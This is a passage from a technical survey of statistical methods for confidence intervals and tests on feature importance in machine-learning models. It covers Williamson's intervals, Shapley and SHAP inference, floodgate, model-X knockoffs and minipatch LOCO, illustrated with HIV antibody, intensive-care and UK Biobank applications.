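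$$0.04\pm1.96\times\frac{0.314}{\sqrt{1000}},$$

or about 0.021 to 0.059. LOCO's interval for the mean uses the same arithmetic, but an interval for the best possible predictors also requires both models to learn fast enough.

*Cross-fitting* keeps training and test patients apart, as sample splitting does, but without wasting data. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five parts, trains the models on four and measures performance on the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the five results. The five rounds produce different models, but this doesn't matter for a population target because they all estimate the same best predictor.

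Williamson and colleagues tested the method on simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two independent features, with true accuracy importances of 0.136 and 0.236. They generated 1,000 datasets at each sample size, from 100 to 4,000. With cross-fitting, the share of intervals that contained the true value approached 95% as the samples grew. Without it, that share was never above half for AUC intervals from random forests, and was sometimes close to zero. A simple regression of the correct form did equally well with or without cross-fitting.

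With 500 observations, adding irrelevant features to bring the total to between 50 and 200 made the estimates for the two real features more biased and lowered coverage. With 3,000 observations, the results were again close to those with two features. Correlation also changed the true importance being estimated. When an irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.7 with the first real one, the real feature's accuracy importance fell from 0.136 to 0.081, while the importance of the two together stayed at 0.136.

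### When the feature adds nothing

Like LOCO's interval for the mean, this interval fails when a feature is useless, because the differences between the two models vanish. The estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and a test may reject far too often or almost never, depending on which shrinks faster.

Williamson and colleagues solve this with another data split. They measure the full model's performance on one half of the patients and the smaller model's on the other half, with cross-fitting inside each half. The sampling errors in the two measurements are then independent and can't cancel, so the standard error stays well above zero. In their simulations, the test rejected a true null hypothesis at about the intended rate when they also used cross-fitting.

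The extra split greatly reduces power. Suppose the two models in the earlier example are right about 84% and 80% of patients, and the hospital measures each on a separate group of 500. The standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.024, so an importance of 0.04 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero instead of four, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. The paper describes a more powerful test as an important unmet need. It also suggests testing whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold instead of zero, because even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

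### Which parts of HIV affect an antibody?

VRC01 is an antibody that can neutralize many variants of HIV-1, and two randomized trials tested whether it prevents infection. Researchers wanted to know which parts of the virus's outer protein determine how well VRC01 works, but there were too many candidates to test them all in the trial data. To make a shortlist, Williamson and colleagues analysed laboratory results for 611 viruses, with about 800 features in 13 groups of interest. They predicted whether a low concentration of VRC01 neutralized half of the virus, using a *Super Learner*, which takes a weighted average of several algorithms' predictions and chooses the weights by cross-validation.

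When importance was measured by AUC, five of the 13 groups were significant at the corrected level of $0.05/13\approx0.0038$. The p-value was $7.0\times10^{-9}$ for the sites where the virus attaches to human cells and $8.1\times10^{-9}$ for the sites where the antibody binds. The result for the attachment sites agrees with laboratory experiments in which changes at those sites altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01. Accuracy gave a similar ranking, but the importances and p-values differed greatly between the two measures.

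These results show what each group adds to the virus's geographic region alone. A supplementary analysis instead examined what each group adds to all the other features. Only the antibody's binding sites remained significant, and only by AUC (p = 0.0006). One likely reason is that the groups can substitute for one another, since one group, for example, consists of sites that tend to vary with the binding sites. But the supplementary analysis also used a different outcome, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change was due to substitution.

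### Sharing the credit among substitutes

In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) extend the population Shapley values described earlier to measures such as AUC, so that features that can substitute for one another share the credit.

The obstacle is the number of models. With 37 features, the Shapley values involve about 137 billion sets of features, each with its own best predictor. Williamson and Feng draw a random sample of sets, and prove that the number of draws needs to grow only in proportion to the number of patients. With $\gamma n$ draws, the variance of the estimate is approximately

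$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sets}}^2}{\gamma}\right).$$

The first term comes from the limited number of patients and the second from the limited number of sets. If the two variances are equal, two draws per patient make the standard error 22% larger than it would be with every set, and ten draws make it 5% larger. The first term remains even with unlimited computing, so there is little point in making the second one tiny. The sampling also picks very small and very large sets more often, so many draws repeat a set the analyst has already trained a model for.

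Williamson and Feng applied the method to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features to see which features predict death in hospital. They needed models for only 119 different sets of features, and each analysis took two hours. They ran one analysis with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and one with neural networks. The two importance rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71, so they put about 85% of feature pairs in the same order. The corresponding correlation was 0.37 for SHAP and 0.39 for LIME.

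We would expect this if the Shapley estimates describe the patients and the SHAP and LIME scores describe the models. Still, two algorithms can agree because both miss the same pattern. The confidence intervals were also wide, and although the trees and networks both ranked a feature based on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, first, the trees chose its average and the networks its maximum.

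### Intervals for average SHAP scores

Software often summarizes SHAP scores by averaging their absolute values or their squares over all patients. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for both averages, using the SHAP scores of the true regression function, not those of a fitted model, to define them. Errors in the estimated scores affect the estimated averages directly because the averages do not measure the performance of a best predictor, so the analyst has to debias the estimates.

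Suppose a patient's true SHAP score is $\phi=0.50$ and the estimate is $\hat\phi=0.55$. The squares are 0.25 and 0.3025, so the error is 0.0525, about as large as the error in the score itself. The remedy is to add $2\hat\phi(\phi-\hat\phi)$, the slope of the square times the error in the score. This gives

$$0.3025+2\times0.55\times(0.50-0.55)=0.2475,$$

which is wrong by only 0.0025, the square of 0.05.

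If the regression function is known, the analyst can estimate $\phi$ without bias by using other patients as the background. In practice the regression function must be estimated too, so a second correction uses the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. It gives these gaps weights that depend on how common each mixture of two patients' features is in the real population. As with shuffling, the method can't work if some mixtures, such as pregnant men, never occur.

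The first correction works for the square because a straight line approximates a smooth curve very well over short distances. But the absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Suppose the true score is 0.02 and the estimate is −0.03. The corrected square is wrong by 0.0025, as before. The corrected absolute value is $0.03-(0.02+0.03)=-0.02$, which is wrong by 0.04, almost as much as the estimate's own error of 0.05. If a feature has no effect on some patients, their true scores are exactly zero and their estimates fall on either side of zero by chance, so the slope in the correction keeps switching between −1 and 1, even with unlimited data.

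Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta=10$, a score of 0.3 counts as 0.299 but a score of 0.05 counts as only 0.023. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the curve sharper near zero, which weakens the correction. The analyst has to increase $\beta$ with the sample size at a rate that makes both problems disappear in the limit.

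This makes the absolute value harder to estimate. For the square, the error in the estimated SHAP scores has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and some products of other errors also have to shrink fast enough. For the absolute value, the error in the scores has to shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$, provided small nonzero scores are not unusually common. With 10,000 patients, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-3/8}$ is about 0.03. An algorithm whose error shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$ would be fast enough for the square but too slow for the absolute value.

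The standard error again vanishes when a feature never matters. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. They measured how accurately a neural network learned the SHAP scores, not how often the intervals covered the target. With five features, the mean squared error of the debiased method fell from 0.681 at 500 observations to 0.141 at 20,000. The typical error shrank roughly like $n^{-0.21}$, which is too slow for either interval. The rate might improve in larger samples, but the experiment gives no evidence that the condition holds even for a small simulated problem.

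### Nobody can check the learning rate

All these intervals work with any algorithm that learns fast enough. They are asymptotic and still require assumptions, although the analyst doesn't have to specify the form of the relationship. Critics can object that the analyst can't use data to check whether an algorithm learns fast enough, because a rate describes what happens as the data grow without limit, and the analyst has one sample. Even at that sample size, the analyst can't tell how far the model is from the best predictor. If the model's mean squared error on test data is 1.05, the outcome might contain noise of variance 1 and the model might be missing 0.05, or the noise might have variance 1.05 and the model might be perfect.

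According to a classical result, if an analyst assumes only that the regression function has $s$ derivatives in $d$ features, the best guaranteed error shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is greater than $d/2$, so 20 features require more than ten derivatives. Algorithms can learn faster if the regression function has a simpler structure, for example if only a few features matter, but then the guarantee depends on that structure.

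Defenders reply that the condition may need to hold only approximately. Williamson and Feng simulated 200 features, of which three affected the outcome directly, and estimated the Shapley importances with boosted trees. Boosted trees do not necessarily learn at the required rate, yet coverage approached 95% as the sample grew to 4,000. This is encouraging, but the test was easy for boosted trees. The true function was a sum of step functions, each of a single feature, and so was the fitted model, because they limited each tree to one split. Real data may not suit an algorithm so well.

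A Super Learner makes the condition more plausible, because only one of its candidate algorithms has to learn fast enough, and averaging models can reduce error further. Better debiasing may also help in small samples. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (Wang, Zhou and Hooker, 2024) studies the importance score computed by redrawing a feature from its distribution given the other features. The usual method adds one correction to the estimate. Targeted learning instead adjusts the estimated data distribution repeatedly until the correction is zero, then computes the importance from the adjusted distribution.

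Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in each setting on 80 simulated datasets of 1,500 observations each. Targeted learning had better coverage and less bias with random forests and support vector machines. It also did better with additive models, except when the features were highly correlated. With only 80 datasets, a measured coverage near 95% can easily be off by five percentage points, so small differences in coverage mean little. The paper uses only simulations because we can't check an interval's coverage on real data.

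An analyst who doubts the learning rate can make a more modest claim about the two trained models. With a single split into training and test data, the same interval still describes the difference between them, as in LOCO. An analyst who knows how the features are distributed can instead use *floodgate*, which gives a valid lower limit on a feature's importance even if the model is poor.

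## What does knowing the distribution of the features buy?

Intervals for the best possible predictor depend on how fast a model learns the outcome, which nobody can check. The *model-X assumption* instead requires the analyst to know the distribution of a feature given the other features, but lets the outcome depend on the features in any way. As Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Panning for Gold*, this reverses the usual practice in regression, which assumes a formula for the outcome and as little as possible about the features. Under the model-X assumption, the analyst can run tests that are exact at any sample size. Floodgate adds a lower limit on a feature's importance that remains valid even when the model is bad.

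### When the assumption is credible

The assumption that the distribution of the features is known is safest when researchers set the features themselves, because the distribution is then part of the design. In some gene experiments they decide which genes to switch off, and in a sensitivity analysis of a climate model they choose the inputs. In conjoint analysis, a type of survey experiment, they show people invented profiles with randomly chosen attributes.

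Geneticists come close to knowing the distribution of the features without running an experiment. Candès and colleagues argue that scientists understand single-letter differences in DNA, known as SNPs, much better than they understand how these differences cause a complicated disease. The third case is a large supply of unlabelled data. A hospital might know the outcomes of 500 patients but have the same blood tests for 100,000 others, and it can use all the tests to estimate how their results vary together.

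It is harder to justify assuming that the distribution is known for the oncologist's gene-activity measurements, because nobody assigns them at random and no simple law describes their joint distribution. The distribution has to be estimated from other tumours, so the assumption holds only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### A lower limit from any model

Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, choose a target quantity called the *minimum mean squared error gap*. For a feature $X$, the other features $Z$ and the outcome $Y$, it is

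$$\mathcal I^2=\mathbb E\bigl(Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid Z]\bigr)^2-\mathbb E\bigl(Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid X,Z]\bigr)^2 .$$

This is the rise in squared error when the best possible predictor loses the feature. It equals Williamson and colleagues' importance before they divide by the outcome's variance. Floodgate gives a lower limit for its square root, $\mathcal I$, which has the same units as the outcome.

The method needs a working model $\mu$, usually trained on half of the data. The analyst isolates the part of its prediction that varies with $X$ when $Z$ stays fixed:

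$$h(X,Z)=\mu(X,Z)-\mathbb E[\mu(X,Z)\mid Z].$$

This step uses the distribution of $X$ given $Z$. Let $h^*$ be the same part of the best possible predictor. Then $\mathcal I^2=\mathbb E[h^{*2}]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every working model,

$$f(\mu)=\frac{\mathbb E[h^*h]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h^2]}}\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[h^{*2}]}=\mathcal I .$$

The analyst doesn't know $h^*$, but can estimate $\mathbb E[h^*h]$ from data by replacing $h^*$ with the outcome $Y$, which is the sum of $\mathbb E[Y\mid Z]$, $h^*$ and noise. The product of $h$ and $\mathbb E[Y\mid Z]$ averages zero because $h$ averages zero for each value of $Z$. The product of $h$ and the noise also averages zero, so $\mathbb E[h^*h]=\mathbb E[Yh]$.

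For each of $n$ cases that played no part in training, the analyst computes $R_i=Y_i\,h(X_i,Z_i)$ and $V_i=\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X_i,Z_i)\mid Z_i)$. Their averages $\bar R$ and $\bar V$ estimate the numerator of $f(\mu)$ and the square of its denominator, so $\hat f=\bar R/\sqrt{\bar V}$ estimates $f(\mu)$ itself. The lower limit is

$$L=\hat f-z_\alpha\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 95% limit, and $s$ is the standard deviation, across the cases, of

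$$\frac{R_i}{\sqrt{\bar V}}-\frac{\hat f\,V_i}{2\bar V}.$$

This expression comes from approximating the ratio by a straight line near its true value.

Zhang and Janson prove that if $\mathbb E[Y^{12}]$ and $\mathbb E[\mu^{12}(X,Z)]$ are finite, then

$$\mathbb P(L\le\mathcal I)\ge1-\alpha-O(n^{-1/2}).$$

The twelfth-moment condition excludes outcomes and predictions with very heavy tails. The last term means coverage may fall short of 95% by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, but the analyst doesn't know the constant. So floodgate's guarantee is asymptotic even when the analyst knows the feature distribution exactly.

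If $h$ and $V_i$ have no simple formula, the analyst can redraw $X$ several times for each case and use the average and variance of the model's outputs instead. The theorem still holds under a mild extra condition. Zhang and Janson found surprisingly little difference between two redraws and infinitely many.

### A bad model costs tightness, not validity

In the example with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and a correlation of 0.9, the true gap for $X_1$ is 0.19, and its square root is 0.436. As the data grow, the lower limit converges to $f(\mu)$, which depends on the working model.

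| Working model | $f(\mu)$ for $X_1$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1$, or any positive multiple of it | 0.436 |
| $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 0.436 |
| $x_1+0.5x_1^2$ | 0.316 |
| $x_1^2$ | 0 |
| $-x_1$ | −0.436, reported as 0 |

The model $x_1$ has $h=X_1-0.9X_2$, so $\mathbb E[Yh]$ and $\mathbb E[h^2]$ are both 0.19 and the ratio is $0.19/\sqrt{0.19}=0.436$. Multiplying the model by a positive constant or adding any function of $X_2$ leaves the ratio unchanged, so $g=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ does as well as the best possible predictor. The ratio for $X_2$ in $g$ is correctly zero, although shuffling made $X_2$ look important in the same model.

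The model $x_1^2$ fails because the square tends to rise with $X_1$ when $X_2$ is positive and to fall when $X_2$ is negative, so the two effects cancel. A lower limit of zero is valid but useless, and more data can't improve it.

With 1,000 cases and the model $x_1$, $s$ is about 1.48 and the lower limit is typically $0.436-0.077=0.359$. The hospital can report with 95% confidence that losing $X_1$ raises the best achievable squared error by at least $0.359^2\approx0.13$. Zhang and Janson also let the analyst first subtract any fixed function of the other features from the outcome. Subtracting $0.9X_2$ reduces the noise and raises the typical limit to 0.375.

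Williamson and colleagues' intervals lose their coverage if the model's error shrinks too slowly as the sample size $n$ grows. With floodgate, the model's error affects only the distance between the lower limit and the true value. Under some further conditions, this distance shrinks at the rate of the model's mean squared error plus $n^{-1/2}$.

Zhang and Janson compared the two methods on an outcome that followed a sine wave in one feature, with $\mathcal I$ fixed at 0.5. Both methods became more conservative as the wave's frequency increased and it became harder to learn, and both kept at least the nominal coverage. Floodgate's limits were consistently closer to 0.5, probably in part because the other method's extra data split adds noise. Floodgate also had the advantage of using the exact feature distribution, which the other method does not use.

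### No useful upper limit

Floodgate can show that a feature matters, but not that it doesn't. The squared error of a model without the feature is an upper limit for $\mathcal I^2$, since removing the feature can't add more error than that model has in total. In the example, this limit is 1.19 for $X_1$, while the true gap is 0.19.

Zhang and Janson prove that no method can do better in general, even if it uses the exact feature distribution. Suppose an upper limit has 95% coverage in large samples for every outcome distribution with finite variance. Then, in at least 95% of large samples, it exceeds the true gap by at least the variance of the noise, which is 1 in the example. Roughly speaking, no method can use a finite sample to distinguish pure noise from an extremely jagged function of the feature. Therefore, a hospital that wants to prove that a blood test is unnecessary has to assume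 something about the outcome, for instance that it varies smoothly with the test result.

### What happens if the assumed distribution is wrong

Suppose the hospital believes the correlation is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, and applies floodgate to the useless feature $X_2$ with the model $g$. It computes $h=0.5(X_2-0.8X_1)$, which is still correlated with $X_1$, and $X_1$ affects the outcome. The ratio is then $0.05/0.3\approx0.167$ instead of zero. With 1,000 cases, the lower limit would be above zero in nearly every sample.

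Subtracting a prediction from the outcome first helps a lot. If the hospital subtracts $0.9X_1$, which it believes is the average of $g$ given $X_1$, the ratio falls to 0.017. It would then report $X_2$ in about 17% of samples, which is still more than three times the promised 5%.

Zhang and Janson bound how far such errors can raise the lower limit above the true value. The bound grows with the distance between the true and assumed distributions. It shrinks as the working model gets worse, because a bad model leaves a margin between $f(\mu)$ and $\mathcal I$. Useless features have no such margin, so the errors are most dangerous for the features that can produce false findings.

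In simulations with 1,100 observations and 1,000 features, Zhang and Janson estimated the feature distribution from the same data. Coverage fell slightly below the target only when they used very few observations for the estimate. This was a favourable test because the features were normally distributed, as the estimate assumed, and neighbouring features had a correlation of only 0.3.

A variant called *co-sufficient floodgate* requires only the form of the distribution, not all its parameters. The analyst divides the cases into batches and redraws the feature within each batch while preserving certain totals, such as the sum of the feature's values. These totals are chosen to contain all the batch's information about the unknown parameters, so the redraws don't depend on those parameters. In one normal model, the number of cases in each batch must exceed the number of features by more than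 two. With 50 features and batches of 300, the lower limits were nearly as high as with full knowledge of the distribution.

### Platelet counts in the UK Biobank

Zhang and Janson applied floodgate to platelet counts and 591,513 SNPs from 361,128 unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. An earlier study of the same data had selected groups of neighbouring SNPs at seven levels of detail, and Zhang and Janson computed lower limits for the 248 selected groups on chromosome 12. They used a *hidden Markov model* for the feature distribution, which treats each person's DNA as a mosaic of a few ancestral patterns. Their working model was a lasso that also included age and sex.

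The earlier study showed which groups were related to platelet count, but not how strongly. Floodgate showed that the signal was spread very unevenly, with a lower limit of zero for some selected groups. This could help a geneticist choose which region to study next, since the groups that the earlier study located most precisely did not always have the highest limits.

The earlier study had selected its groups using all the data, including the half that floodgate used, which would normally bias the results. Zhang and Janson avoid this by reporting a lower confidence limit of zero for every unselected group, because reducing such a limit can't make it wrong. But the 95% confidence level applies to each limit separately, so on average up to 12 of the 248 could be too high. The lasso can't represent interactions between SNPs, so the true importances may be well above the limits.

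### Tests that redraw the feature

If the question is only whether a feature adds anything, the same knowledge gives an exact test, which Candès and colleagues call the *conditional randomization test*. The null hypothesis is that the feature is independent of the response given the other features. The analyst computes any importance score for the feature, then redraws the whole column many times from its distribution given the other features, computing the score each time. Under the null hypothesis, the real column is another such draw, so the rank of its score gives a valid p-value, as in the Interpretability Randomization Test.

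Testing 1,000 features with 1,000 redraws each can require training a million models. Several related tests need less computation or are more robust.

| Method | What it draws | What it compares | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional randomization test | New columns for one feature, given the others | Importance scores for the real and new columns | False findings for each feature |
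| Holdout randomization test | New values in held-out data only | One fixed model's error on real and new values | False findings for each feature |
| Conditional permutation test | Weighted reshuffles of the real values | A score for the real order and the reshuffled orders | False findings for each feature |
| Model-X knockoffs | One artificial copy of every feature | Each feature's importance and its copy's | FDR of the whole list |
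| Conditional predictive impact | A knockoff copy of one feature or group | One fixed model's error, case by case | False findings for each feature, with a lower confidence limit |

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) trains the model once and redraws features only in the held-out data, which replaces the million rounds of training with a million rounds of prediction. Much as with floodgate, a poor model reduces the test's power, but the p-values remain valid. The analyst then applies a correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg to control the FDR.

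The *conditional permutation test* of Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) rearranges the values already in the data, favouring arrangements that are likely under the feature distribution. Suppose two patients have $X_2$ values of 1 and 1.1 and $X_1$ values of 0.9 and 0.99. Exchanging their $X_1$ values is almost as plausible as leaving them alone, so the test exchanges them 49% of the time. If the second patient instead had an $X_2$ of −1 and an $X_1$ of −0.9, the chance of an exchange would be about one in 25 million. Ordinary shuffling would make both exchanges equally often.

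The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a simpler version that does not require knowing the distribution of the features. If the only other feature is whether a patient smokes, the analyst shuffles the gene's values separately among smokers and non-smokers, which is exactly valid. With continuous measurements, however, no two patients match, so each group has only one patient and shuffling within it changes nothing.

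### Knockoffs for a whole list

*Model-X knockoffs* test all the features together. The analyst creates an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A copy therefore relates to the other features as its original does, but adds no information about the outcome.

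The analyst then trains a model on the originals and copies together. A common score for each feature is the size of its lasso coefficient minus the size of its copy's. For a feature that adds nothing, this score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst selects features with the threshold rule that the One-Shot Feature Test also uses for single predictions. With this rule, knockoffs control the FDR exactly at any sample size, for any number of features and any relation between the features and the outcome.

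Correlation between features makes it hard to build useful copies. For normally distributed features, a copy has the same covariance with every other feature as its original does, and the analyst can choose only its covariance with the original. In the two-feature example, if the analyst treats both features alike, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. The two are then hard for a model to tell apart, so the test has low power.

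In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) use the copies to measure a feature's *conditional predictive impact* (CPI), which is the average rise in a trained model's error when a copy replaces the original. They test the rise with a paired t-test, or in small samples with an exact test that randomly swaps the labels "original" and "copy" within each case. Unlike LOCO, the method needs no second model. It also gives each feature a p-value and a lower confidence limit, which the knockoff list does not.

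The size of the CPI depends on how the analyst builds the copies. For the model $x_1$ in the example, copies that have a correlation of 0.8 with the original feature give a CPI of 0.4, and copies with a correlation of 0.9 give 0.2. Both sets of copies are valid knockoffs. A test of whether the CPI is zero has the same meaning in both cases, but the confidence limits bound different quantities.

In Watson and Wright's simulations, the CPI's error rate stayed within its guaranteed limit with all four kinds of model they tried, while LOCO's exceeded its limit for neural networks with nonlinear data. They also compared the CPI with the knockoff list on 300 observations of 1,000 features. The CPI had more power when the features were independent but less when neighbouring features had a correlation above 0.5.

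Watson and Wright's cancer application is less convincing. They used data on 13,064 genes from each of 94 breast tumours to test 2,609 gene sets for a link with an aggressive subtype. At a 5% FDR, the CPI selected 660 sets, compared with 137 and 74 for two standard methods. Watson and Wright find this notable because a conditional test should, if anything, have less power. But bad copies would also produce a long list, and 94 tumours are very few for learning how 13,064 genes vary together. Watson and Wright warn that the CPI will not in general control its error rate if the copies are poor.

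### Is the feature distribution easier to learn?

The main objection to all these methods is that the feature distribution can be as hard to learn as the outcome. Even if 1,000 features are jointly normal, their covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. If the features are not jointly normal, the covariances don't determine the distribution.

Knowing the distribution may not be enough either. In *Metropolized Knockoff Sampling*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider an analyst who can look up the probability density at any point, up to a constant factor, but knows nothing else about the distribution. They prove that any procedure that makes valid knockoffs for every such distribution needs at least $2^k-1$ lookups, where $k$ is the number of features whose knockoff copies differ from the originals. When $k$ is 30, that is more than a billion lookups. An analyst can avoid these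 lookups by using the original features as the copies, but then the test has no power.

The problem is manageable when the dependence between features has a simple structure. If each feature depends directly only on its neighbours in a chain, the number of lookups grows in proportion to the number of features. The algorithm that Bates and colleagues propose uses this structure, and also handles more complicated networks that are not too densely connected. This helps explain why knockoffs suit DNA, which a chain describes reasonably well. The lower bound applies only to making knockoffs for many features jointly. Floodgate and the randomization tests redraw one feature at a time, which is much easier to compute.

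Several results show that small errors in the distribution do limited harm. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that if a measure of the error is at most $\epsilon$ for every feature, the FDR rises by a factor of at most about $e^\epsilon$. With a 10% target, the FDR is then at most about 11% for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 16.5% for $\epsilon=0.5$. A matching result shows that no guarantee covering every FDR method could be much better when $\epsilon$ is small. The error adds up over the observations, so an estimate good enough for 500 labelled patients may not be good enough for 50,000.

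The same holds for related methods. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) proves for a newer version of knockoffs that the loss of FDR control vanishes as the estimate of the feature distribution improves. *ARK* (2023) studies knockoffs built from an approximate distribution, and describes an earlier proof that the FDR is controlled in the limit for normally distributed features, provided it changes only gradually with the covariance matrix. Berrett and colleagues show that the worst-case rise in false findings is no larger for the conditional permutation test than for the conditional randomization test.

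These results don't give the size of the error, but the analyst can reduce it with unlabelled data. For floodgate, Zhang and Janson show that if the analyst has the right parametric form for the feature distribution, it is enough to estimate the distribution from many more cases than the method itself uses. The hospital with 100,000 unlabelled patients and 500 labelled ones can do this, but a laboratory with 94 tumours cannot.

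In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) control the FDR without estimating the feature distribution. Their method replaces a feature with a constant, such as its mean, and measures how much the model's error rises. With 1,000 features and five-fold cross-fitting, it trains five models, while LOCO needs at least 1,001.

The method measures the error on one half of the test cases with the feature set to the constant, and on the other half with the feature's real values. For a useless feature, the two errors differ only because of how the cases were split. If all the features shared one split, the useless ones would get nearly the same score and could all be positive. Wen and colleagues therefore draw a new split for each feature, which makes the scores of useless features nearly independent and about equally likely to be positive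 or negative. A threshold rule similar to that of knockoffs can then estimate the share of false findings.

The guarantee is asymptotic and again depends on modelling the outcome well, because the model must approach the best possible predictor fast enough. If training produced $g$ in the two-feature example, replacing $X_2$ with its mean would raise the error by 0.20, and the method would tend to report $X_2$ even though it is useless. Some such condition is unavoidable. Watson and Wright note that Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence is both valid for all distributions and useful. An analyst with many unlabelled cases has reason to prefer the model-X assumption, while one with many labelled cases and a model that predicts well may prefer to rely on the model.

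## What happens when the model is trained again?

LOCO and AICO give intervals for models that already exist. But a hospital retrains its model as new patients arrive, and the next model may use the features differently, as the almost equally accurate $f$ and $g$ do in the two-feature example. Even on the same data, a neural network can end up with different weights if training starts from another random seed. An interval for one network is therefore not enough to show that networks trained on such patients generally rely on a gene.

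### Thousands of small models

One remedy is to make the model less sensitive to its training data. Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, train thousands of small models, each on a *minipatch*, a random subset of both the patients and the features. The final model averages their predictions. With 500 patients and 200 features, each minipatch might contain 22 patients and 14 features, roughly the square roots of the totals.

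The hospital can then compute LOCO scores without training any more models. Of the 10,000 minipatches, about 9,560 leave out a given patient, and the hospital averages the predictions for that patient from the models trained on them. About 8,890 of these minipatches also leave out a given gene, and averaging the predictions from their models gives the prediction without the gene. The patient's score is the difference between the errors of the two averages. The hospital computes this score for all 500 patients, then computes the usual normal interval for the mean. It doesn't need to split the data, because every patient is used for both training and testing.

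The 500 scores come from overlapping sets of models, so they are not independent. The proof therefore uses a central limit theorem for cross-validation, which requires that no single patient affects the model much. Minipatches ensure this for any base algorithm, because each patient appears in only 4.4% of them, so replacing one patient can move the averaged prediction by at most 4.4% of the largest gap between two minipatch predictions.

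The coverage guarantee is asymptotic and depends on several conditions. The gap between minipatch predictions must be bounded, the number of patients per minipatch must grow more slowly than the square root of the total number of patients, and the number of minipatches must grow faster than that total. The error measure must not be too sensitive to small changes in the prediction, a condition that absolute error meets. As in ordinary LOCO, useless features are a problem because their scores hardly vary, so Gan and colleagues add a small margin to the standard error. The theorem does not specify a constant in this margin, and they set it to 0.000005 after trying several values. With 500 patients, the margin barely widens the interval, so the evidence for coverage at that size comes from simulations. In these, 90% intervals for a useless feature contained the target about 90% of the time, but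 with only 50 repetitions the measured coverage could easily be off by eight percentage points.

The table compares methods on simulated data with 500 observations and 200 features, using decision trees in the minipatches and random forests elsewhere. The F1 score is 1 if a method reports exactly the real features and 0 if it finds none of them. The generalized covariance measure (GCM) predicts both the outcome and the feature from the other features, then tests whether the two prediction errors are correlated.

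| Method | F1, linear data | F1, nonlinear data | Seconds, linear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minipatch LOCO | 0.93 | 0.68 | 24 |
| LOCO with a data split | 0.00 | 0.73 | 739 |
| Williamson and colleagues' method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 691 |
| GCM | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1,570 |
| Conditional predictive impact | 0.12 | 0.39 | 19 |
| Floodgate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 155 |

Minipatches help less when the model is simple and quick to train. With ridge regression, a linear method, minipatches took 21 seconds and LOCO with a split took 24. On linear data, minipatches had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for LOCO with a split.

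### What a minipatch score measures

Minipatch scores describe an unusual model. Any given feature appears in only 7% of the minipatches, so it has little influence on the averaged prediction. For a linear model with independent features, Gan and colleagues show that the score in squared error is approximately

$$2\gamma\left(\beta_j^2-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\beta_k^2\right),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, $M$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the share of features in each minipatch. The subtracted term arises because dropping a feature makes room for the others. If nine of 200 features have a coefficient of 5 and a tenth has a coefficient of 1, the tenth gets a score slightly below zero, even though the outcome depends on it.

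Features that can substitute for each other are less of a problem here than in ordinary LOCO. If two features are identical, many minipatches contain only one of them, so dropping either one worsens the averaged prediction and both score above zero. But a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one can score above zero for the same reason. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the test flagged such a feature as important more often than the nominal 10% of the time.

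The main theorem covers only the ensemble trained on the data at hand. A second theorem extends the interval to the average score over all training sets, which is closer to what the researcher wants to know, but it assumes that scores barely change from one training set to the next. Gan and colleagues prove a version without this assumption for linear models with independent features. For other models, they report simulations in which the scores varied little between training sets.

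### Sampling the useful features more often

Uniform sampling wastes most of the minipatches when few features matter. If five of 500 features matter and each minipatch has about 24 features, 78% of the minipatches contain none of the five. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) therefore train in rounds. After each round, features with higher LOCO scores get a higher chance of entering the next minipatches. *LOCO-AdaMP*, from September 2026, adds confidence intervals for the ensemble trained in the last round.

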